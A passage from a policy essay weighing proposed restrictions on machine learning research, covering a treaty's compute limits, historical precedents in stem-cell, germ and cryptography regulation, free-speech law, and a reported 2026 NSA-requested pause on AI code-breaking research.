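| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list |
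| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Over 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so the statistician could carry on as before. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in mid-2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

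A separate article restricts research regardless of how much compute it uses. It covers methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it. It also covers ways of training outside monitored buildings, advances in making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or climate modelling, is exempt as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

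The protein model is lawful under these rules, but a very large one would need special permission. The faster chip is probably restricted. The optimiser is lawful unless somebody shows that it also makes general models much cheaper to train.

The interpretability result is the hardest case to classify, because the exemptions name applications but not safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. Interpretability may be part of that work. The technical body could classify it as controlled research, which continues under monitoring, but the safety researcher would still need to know whether she could publish.

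The boundary depends heavily on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". A division of the technical body would interpret them, answer researchers' questions and adjust the boundary. This improves on the 1970s, when Hellman asked the NSA which topics to avoid and its staff would not tell him. But the body's director could move the boundary immediately for 30 days if a delay would be dangerous, which would make it hard for a doctoral student to plan three years of work.

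Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. They also find no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they count total computing capacity.

The number of people a restriction affects depends on what work it covers. The leading AI companies employ an estimated 5,000 technical staff, and an estimated 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Several million people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could plausibly interview the first group, but a vague rule could worry people in all three groups.

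### Why the drafters accept the cost

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but argue that it is necessary here because better methods would weaken the treaty's compute limits every year.

Without a restriction on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which supporters of the restriction think would be wrong even if it were possible. They see restricting a fairly small number of researchers as less intrusive.

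They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size could undermine the treaty with little warning. Researchers might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs few chips, in which case counting chips would achieve little.

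They weigh the lost benefits against these dangers and conclude that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify giving up those benefits. They hope the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI, even if it has to be somewhat broad within the field.

People who think extinction is much less likely will weigh the treaty's drawbacks differently, as will people who accept the 10% estimate but doubt that the treaty would work, since a failed ban has the same drawbacks without removing the danger. The weakest step in the argument is the hope that the treaty would do negligible damage outside AI, because so much of the restricted work is also useful elsewhere.

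### What a review of papers would catch

A government might prefer to let research continue but review papers before publication. The numbers in this example do not describe any real system.

Suppose researchers write 200,000 machine learning papers a year, and 1% of them, or 2,000, are of concern. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90% of the concerning papers and wrongly flag only 5% of the rest.

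- Papers of concern flagged: 2,000 × 0.90 = 1,800
- Harmless papers flagged: 198,000 × 0.05 = 9,900
- Total flagged: 11,700

About 85% of the flagged papers (9,900 of 11,700) are harmless. The reviewers still miss 200 papers of concern, which anyone can then read.

The share of false alarms is high because dangerous papers are rare, so more careful reviewers can only partly lower it. If they wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless papers, 52% of the 3,780 papers they flagged would still be harmless.

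A flag need not stop a paper, because a second, closer reading could clear most of the harmless ones with only a delay. But if each flagged paper took an expert ten hours, the second reading would occupy about 65 people full time. These reviewers would have to understand the newest methods, so the government would be hiring from the small group that does the research. Software could do some of the reading, but people would still have to decide the doubtful cases.

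At the 5% error rate, an author who submits five harmless papers a year has a 23% chance of having at least one flagged, if the errors are independent. A vague boundary would make this worse, because two reviewers could disagree about whether the rule covers the same paper.

The NSA's voluntary review in the 1980s had no such problem of scale, because cryptography was still a tiny field.

### What happened to stem-cell research

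In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study existing colonies of cells, known as lines, but needed private or state money to create or study new ones. The boundary was unusually clear because it depended on the date a line began.

To measure the effect of Bush's policy, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted how many times a year American and foreign scientists cited 16 important early papers on these cells. The American share could have fallen just because science was growing in other countries, so they made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also began growing quickly in the United States in 1998, but the policy did not affect it.

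By this comparison, American follow-on research was about 59% lower than foreign research in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

The decline had begun in 2001, when American output was already about half the expected level. Bush announced the policy only in August, and papers in this field take six months to a year to appear. Uncertainty about what the new president would do most likely caused the early drop, which is consistent with a chilling effect. But the study can't fully separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the policy.

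Wealthy institutions coped best. The top 25 American universities lost about 33% of their expected output on average but recovered almost completely, while other American institutions lost 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

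Some of the burden fell on work that the policy allowed. Scientists with federal money for approved lines and private money for new ones had to keep two physically and organisationally separate laboratories. Furman and colleagues also thought that the policy had probably affected research on adult and animal stem cells, because many laboratories combined the methods and scientists could switch between them, so they did not use this research as their main comparison. They did not measure the effect on it, so the study is much better evidence of harm at the boundary than beyond it.

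The quick recovery is a poor guide to what would follow a ban on machine learning research. American stem-cell scientists recovered by finding private donors and foreign partners. A ban would also stop privately funded work, and a worldwide ban would stop the foreign partners. A limit on federal funding would be closer to the stem-cell case, but it would hardly affect the large AI companies, which pay for their own research. It would mainly hurt universities, especially those without rich donors.

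### What happened to research on dangerous germs

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to a white supremacist group, faxed false information on forged letterhead to a supplier of bacteria. The supplier mistook his home for a laboratory and approved an account, and he then ordered plague bacteria by telephone. No law prevented him from owning them. Congress responded with rules on shipping dangerous germs and toxins. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed such germs or toxins. Laboratories now had to register, and their staff needed security checks.

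Dias and colleagues (2010) studied how these rules affected research on anthrax and Ebola, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium which the rules did not cover, for comparison. Morse reports how many papers each million dollars of research funding produced. The last column is calculated from those numbers.

| Organism | Under the rules? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
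|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

If costs for the regulated organisms would otherwise have risen as they did for *Klebsiella*, the rise left to explain is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

The rules can't explain all of that. Morse points out that the study did not allow for changes in the type of research, such as expensive animal experiments in high-security laboratories. He helped design the original rules and worked for the agency that enforces many of them, so he had some interest in defending them, but his objection is sound. Funding also rose steeply after 2001, and new laboratories spend a lot of money before they publish anything.

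Under the rules, the number of papers grew and more institutions took part in the research, but authors left the field faster than *Klebsiella* researchers left theirs. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on security improvements. In a later survey, 93% agreed that these organisms needed regulation.

There is some evidence of spillover in the drop in anthrax papers that American scientists wrote with foreign colleagues. The drop came in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, which the rules were chiefly meant to secure. The effect was not general, since collaboration on Ebola grew.

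Like a restriction on machine learning, the germ rules applied to private as well as public laboratories and allowed approved people to continue. Unlike such a restriction, they had a list. In 2015 it named 65 organisms and toxins, and a microbiologist could check whether a project used any of them. Officials could also correct the list item by item. At first they applied the same controls to everything on it, but after complaints they reserved the strictest controls for 13 especially dangerous agents.

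Under Scher and colleagues' list of approved training techniques, a new technique is off limits for runs above 10²² operations until somebody approves it. A germ, by contrast, is unrestricted until somebody adds it to the list of controlled germs. Requiring approval first closes a loophole for evaders, but it also makes every inventor wait for permission.

Both biological restrictions had clear boundaries, and research still suffered. A vaguer boundary would probably do more harm, although neither study compared the two.

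### Are code and weights speech?

In the United States, the boundary between machine learning and statistics or software also affects whether a restriction is lawful. The First Amendment strongly protects scientific papers, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. A criminal law can also be invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment also covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. Unlike the *Bernstein* ruling, this one was never withdrawn, but it binds only the courts in one group of states. The court also held that the government may regulate code because of what the code does, if the government's interest is important enough.

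The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker. Nobody writes the individual numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing, so a judge could reasonably treat the file as a machine. But researchers publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, and a ban would stop that exchange. People can't easily read compiled programs either, and a court might hesitate to say that software loses all protection once it is compiled. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are protected.

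A limit on the size of training runs is easier to defend, because running a computer for three months is mainly conduct rather than speech, even if the owner hopes to publish the result. Governments can also usually choose which research to pay for, as George W. Bush did with stem cells.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid people to publish or teach prohibited research. They suggest that governments could start by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In the United States, the funding rule would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but the publication rule would be in serious doubt. A treaty would not remove that doubt, because American treaties can't override constitutional rights.

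### Nuclear physics and number theory were general sciences too

Defenders of restriction can reply that earlier governments faced the same difficulty. Nuclear physics also explains how stars shine and how radiation treats tumours, and the mathematics of prime numbers is much older than public-key cryptography. Governments still controlled bombs for decades and encryption products for years.

Nuclear controls also took time to work out. Röhrlich notes that it took more than ten years after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority, and that several people involved in early nuclear policy doubted that anyone could stop the weapons from spreading. Machine learning may lack an agreed boundary with statistics and other software partly because negotiators have hardly begun to look for one.

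This reply refutes the claim that nobody can control any part of a general science. But the controls that lasted applied to things officials could identify, such as kilograms of uranium or the key length in a product. Mathematicians kept publishing about prime numbers throughout. Officials had much more trouble controlling the research itself, which Davida thought nobody could reliably separate from its applications.

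In this respect, machine learning is closer to cryptography than to nuclear physics. Turning a physicist's idea into a weapon required an enormous factory, so a government could control the factory and leave most of the science alone. A programmer can add a better optimiser to the next training run by changing a few lines of code, so anyone who wants to keep it out of frontier models has to act much earlier, when it may still be a paper about regression.

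The lesson that a government can effectively restrict part of a general science therefore partly applies to machine learning. It applies to large training runs and files of weights, which officials can define and sometimes find, though they would have to adjust any limit based on the number of computing operations as training gets cheaper. It is a poor guide to restricting research on methods, because officials would have to judge each idea by what somebody might later do with it.

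## A test case: the 2026 pause on AI code-breaking research

In autumn 2026, several leading AI companies reportedly stopped using their models to look for weaknesses in encryption because the NSA asked them to. Nobody has reported a law or formal order behind the request, so the episode is also a test of how much a government can restrict by asking.

### From open results to a public warning

Before the pause, people had published AI-assisted code-breaking fairly openly. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists the main results. In July, Anthropic reported better attacks on a proposed digital signature method and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. In September, Stephen Weis, an outsider using Anthropic's model Claude, factored RSA-896, a number that cryptographers had set as a public challenge. None of these results endangered systems in use.

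The companies shared other findings only with the government. According to VandeHei, private talks with the Trump administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

The NSA then asked them to pause. According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's at a near standstill since November, and OpenAI had paused too. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency wanted any further research limited to a small team working closely with the NSA.

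These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the October date comes from only one of them. VandeHei said it was unclear whether every company had complied, and the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions. But three news organisations reported the request, so there is little doubt that it was made.

Anthropic kept publishing some of its work. On November 30 it released four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum cryptography standards. These standards are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break the public-key systems in common use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no practical way to break the new standards but had become somewhat less confident that their mathematics would hold up in the long run.

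On December 2 the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The NSA and two other government cyber offices added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". That night eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to upgrade as soon as possible.

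The timing was confusing, because Anthropic had just cast some doubt on the standards that the NSA was telling people to adopt. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that the warning was about weaknesses their researchers had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the government and would not publish their methods.

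*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the public learned of the pauses in stages. The Information reported OpenAI's pause on November 30, The New York Times revealed the NSA's role on December 3, and Axios and Reuters added their accounts on December 6.

### What the NSA is considering

Reuters also reported that the NSA had shared proposed rules with the companies. The rules could require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit how far customers can use commercial models to find flaws in encryption, and let the agency see any significant finding first. As of December 7 these remained proposals. Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

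The pause temporarily prohibits the research, at least for most of the people who were doing it. Clearances and a first look would instead let the research resume in secret. That would recover some of the lost discoveries, but fewer people could check them.

At first glance, the 2026 pause resembles the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s. Researchers who disagreed with the NSA under that system could publish anyway, but nobody has reported whether AI companies could do the same under the pause.

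Only the limit on customers would affect the general public. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But a criminal, a bank testing its own software and a student with a textbook exercise may all type much the same request. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June order blocked more harmless programming requests, and a filter for cryptography could easily block harmless requests from mathematicians.

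### The case for letting the government decide

On a podcast broadcast on December 6, Sam Altman called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. He thought officials were right to decide how companies do code-breaking research and "who sees what when". OpenAI benefits from good relations with Washington, but Altman's argument is reasonable whatever his motives.

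Governments, banks and hospitals all depend on a small number of encryption methods that they can't replace quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are and still expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. Otto reports that federal agencies have until 2030 to move theirs. An attacker who learned of a weakness today might therefore have years to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publication would help attackers more than defenders, and in this case it fairly clearly would.

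The fear of theft is a reason to pause the research itself, not just its publication, because a thief has less to take if nobody has turned a weakness into a complete attack. Someone who steals a mathematical method doesn't have to repeat the search that produced it. Intelligence officials worried that China would steal one, and VandeHei notes that the companies are responsible for their own security.

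The NSA's work includes breaking codes, so it also has a reason to keep weaknesses secret. Its public warning is evidence against the suspicion that it did so here. The agency issued the warning sooner than the three companies had expected and followed it with detailed guidance, and both pleased all of them. VandeHei considers the government's handling smart and proactive. However, The Information had reported OpenAI's pause two days before the warning, so the agency may have doubted it could keep the matter quiet much longer.

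### The case for continuing the research

Soghoian, who expects foreign companies to continue the research, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is a strong objection to a permanent restriction but a weaker one to a temporary restriction, since a delay is useful if people use it to replace vulnerable systems. The objection also depends on foreign companies having good enough models and enough compute, which may be true soon but is hard to judge from outside.

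Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, makes a more precise objection, that a pause stops the testing that gives people reason to trust a cipher. Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She welcomes coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, which may take time, but she distinguishes this caution from slowing down discovery.

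Altman and Goldwasser disagree less than it first appears, because Altman was talking about who should decide and Goldwasser about what they should decide. Both accept that officials should have a say in when a finding becomes public. OpenAI endorsed Goldwasser's view in the joint statement, which cites her point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

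In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the think tank ITIF, Castro (2026) argues that limits on finding flaws could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro also doubts that the NSA is a trustworthy gatekeeper. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken cryptography, including its influence on a government standard for generating keys. The government's standards agency later withdrew the method.

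Open research can ease suspicion of the NSA as well as embarrass it. For years people suspected the agency of planting a weakness in another standard, because it had supplied some numbers without properly explaining where they came from. Hinchcliffe reports that in October 2026 Anthropic's researchers reconstructed how the numbers had probably been generated and concluded that deliberate sabotage was less plausible. That finding was far more persuasive than a denial from the NSA would have been.

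How much defenders lose from a pause depends on which research stops. Once everyone agrees to replace a system, perfecting an attack on it does little for defence, though it may persuade the slowest owners to act, and it creates something worth stealing. Research on the replacement is much more valuable. Organisations are about to spend years installing post-quantum cryptography, and a serious flaw would be far cheaper to fix if someone found it beforehand. A pause that also covered this work would stop the testing when it is most useful. Anthropic's lattice papers suggest that the company could at least publish such work in November, but nobody outside the company knows whether it could start more.

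### The costs named so far

Most of what the public knows about the costs comes from Reuters' two anonymous sources.

| Reported cost | Who reported it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly two months of research at Anthropic | One anonymous source | Consistent with a pause from October, but nobody has said what the work would have found |
| Foreign cryptographers barred from seeing their own work once it is classified | The other anonymous source | A prospect, not something known to have happened |
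| Frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers | Both anonymous sources | No numbers |
| Foreign staff excluded from key research unless companies obtain exemptions | Reuters, in its own analysis | Likely if the clearance rule takes effect |

The source who mentioned the two months compared them with estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison probably overstates the loss, because those estimates concern general ability, while the pause affected one line of research and the companies went on improving their models.

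The threat to foreign cryptographers is more serious because the harm could last. Someone who spends years on a problem and then can't read the results loses that work and can't build a career on it. Even the discoverers of plutonium, who couldn't publish until after the war, could use what they had found. A foreign cryptographer who expects this may prefer a job in another country.

Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value after the NSA's warning. News of the weaknesses caused that loss, which would have been no smaller if the companies had kept working.

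### The four differences in this case

The basic methods of machine learning and the designs of the ciphers are public, but the particular findings are not. Keeping them secret can still delay a rival, though probably not for long. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months. They did not say whether they had found the same ones, but a third company with similar models could plausibly do as well.

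The warning itself also helped rivals. In 1942 a Soviet physicist had to infer an American bomb project from the absence of published papers, whereas in 2026 the US government announced that there was something to find. Tsai quotes specialists who published guesses within about a day about which systems had the weaknesses. The NSA could hardly have avoided this, since few organisations would rush to replace their encryption without being told why.

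If a rival needs 90 days to catch up, secrecy will end before systems have moved to new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving theirs by the end of June 2027 at the latest, about 200 days after their statement, and the federal deadline is years away. A rival may need longer than 90 days, because the companies used models they had not released. Replacing the encryption also doesn't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, which stay at risk for as long as their contents are sensitive.

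Because the research is industrial, the NSA needed to persuade only three companies, and it had a lot of influence over them. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally delays them. A company that refused to pause its cryptography work might worry about getting its next product approved. Anthropic had already lost two models for 18 days because of the June order, and it went public on November 19, during the reported pause. None of this proves that the companies complied out of fear, and they may have agreed with the NSA about the danger.

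Compute makes the pause more effective than a similar request to professors would be. If an attack needs one of the best models and a lot of compute, a researcher who disagrees with the pause can't quit and finish the work at home. But Weis set his record with only a commercial model and graphics chips. Although his result was far from a threat to real systems, people outside the large companies will be able to do more as models improve and the compute needed falls.

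Mathematicians study prime numbers and lattices for reasons unrelated to codes, but a result in either field can turn out to help an attacker. Code-breaking still looks easier to separate from other work than machine learning is from statistics, because officials can list the encryption methods in wide use and restrict attacks on them, much as the germ rules list dangerous organisms. But the companies found the weaknesses while testing what new models could do, so the skill seems to come largely from general progress in mathematics, which the pause did not restrict.

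### How 2026 compares with 1977 to 1981

In both periods the NSA tried to influence research it did not pay for or control, and its legal authority was unclear. Like Hellman, cryptographers at AI companies may have to wait to learn where the limits are. Most other circumstances are different.

| | 1977–1981 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the research | Academics and a few independent inventors | Mainly three companies |
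| What they needed | Mathematical skill and ordinary computers | Unreleased models and a lot of compute |
| What the NSA mainly feared | Foreign governments adopting codes it could not break | Rivals learning to break codes that everyone uses |
| How it applied pressure | Secrecy orders, objections to grants, then voluntary review | Private requests, then proposed rules |
| How researchers responded | They published, protested and talked to reporters | Their employers reportedly paused the work |

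The most striking difference from 1977 is that the companies complied. Meyer's letter that year did not stop Hellman from giving his talks, and the publicity helped the academics. In 2026 the companies kept quiet for weeks or months, and outsiders learned of the pause from leaks. An engineer who objects has less freedom than Hellman did, because the employer owns the model, the computers and the findings.

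The NSA's aims have also partly reversed. In the 1970s it worried that strong encryption would spread, and now it urges people to install stronger encryption quickly. The main harm of the 1990s export rules should therefore not recur, unless the restrictions prevent someone from finding a flaw in the new standards.

### One use of machine learning, or all of it

The pause is good evidence that the US government can quickly get a few American companies to stop a particular kind of research. People who want broader restrictions can fairly cite it against the claim that AI companies will never agree to stop anything. But by early December the pause had lasted only about two months, and it did not bind any foreign companies.

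The companies also had little reason to object to the pause. None of them is known to sell code-breaking, so they gave up little or no revenue, and they rely on encryption themselves. A halt to making models more capable would threaten their main source of revenue, giving them much more reason to resist or cheat. Their quick acceptance of the NSA's request is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a general ban.

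A pause on code-breaking can also have an end date. Once organisations have replaced the vulnerable systems, most of the reason for the pause disappears, though it would still help protect messages that adversaries had already recorded. No known upgrade would similarly remove the risk of losing control of frontier AI, so a halt imposed for that reason might have to last for decades.

In the meantime, the companies' models will keep getting better at mathematics. Within a few years, a customer with an ordinary subscription may be able to find a weakness that took an expert team and an unreleased model to find in 2026, even if nobody has trained a model to break codes. A government that restricts only code-breaking will then have to rely increasingly on filters, which don't work on open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Advocates of a general halt can cite this as a reason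 to restrict the models themselves, though it also supports Goldwasser and Castro's case for finding the remaining weaknesses sooner.
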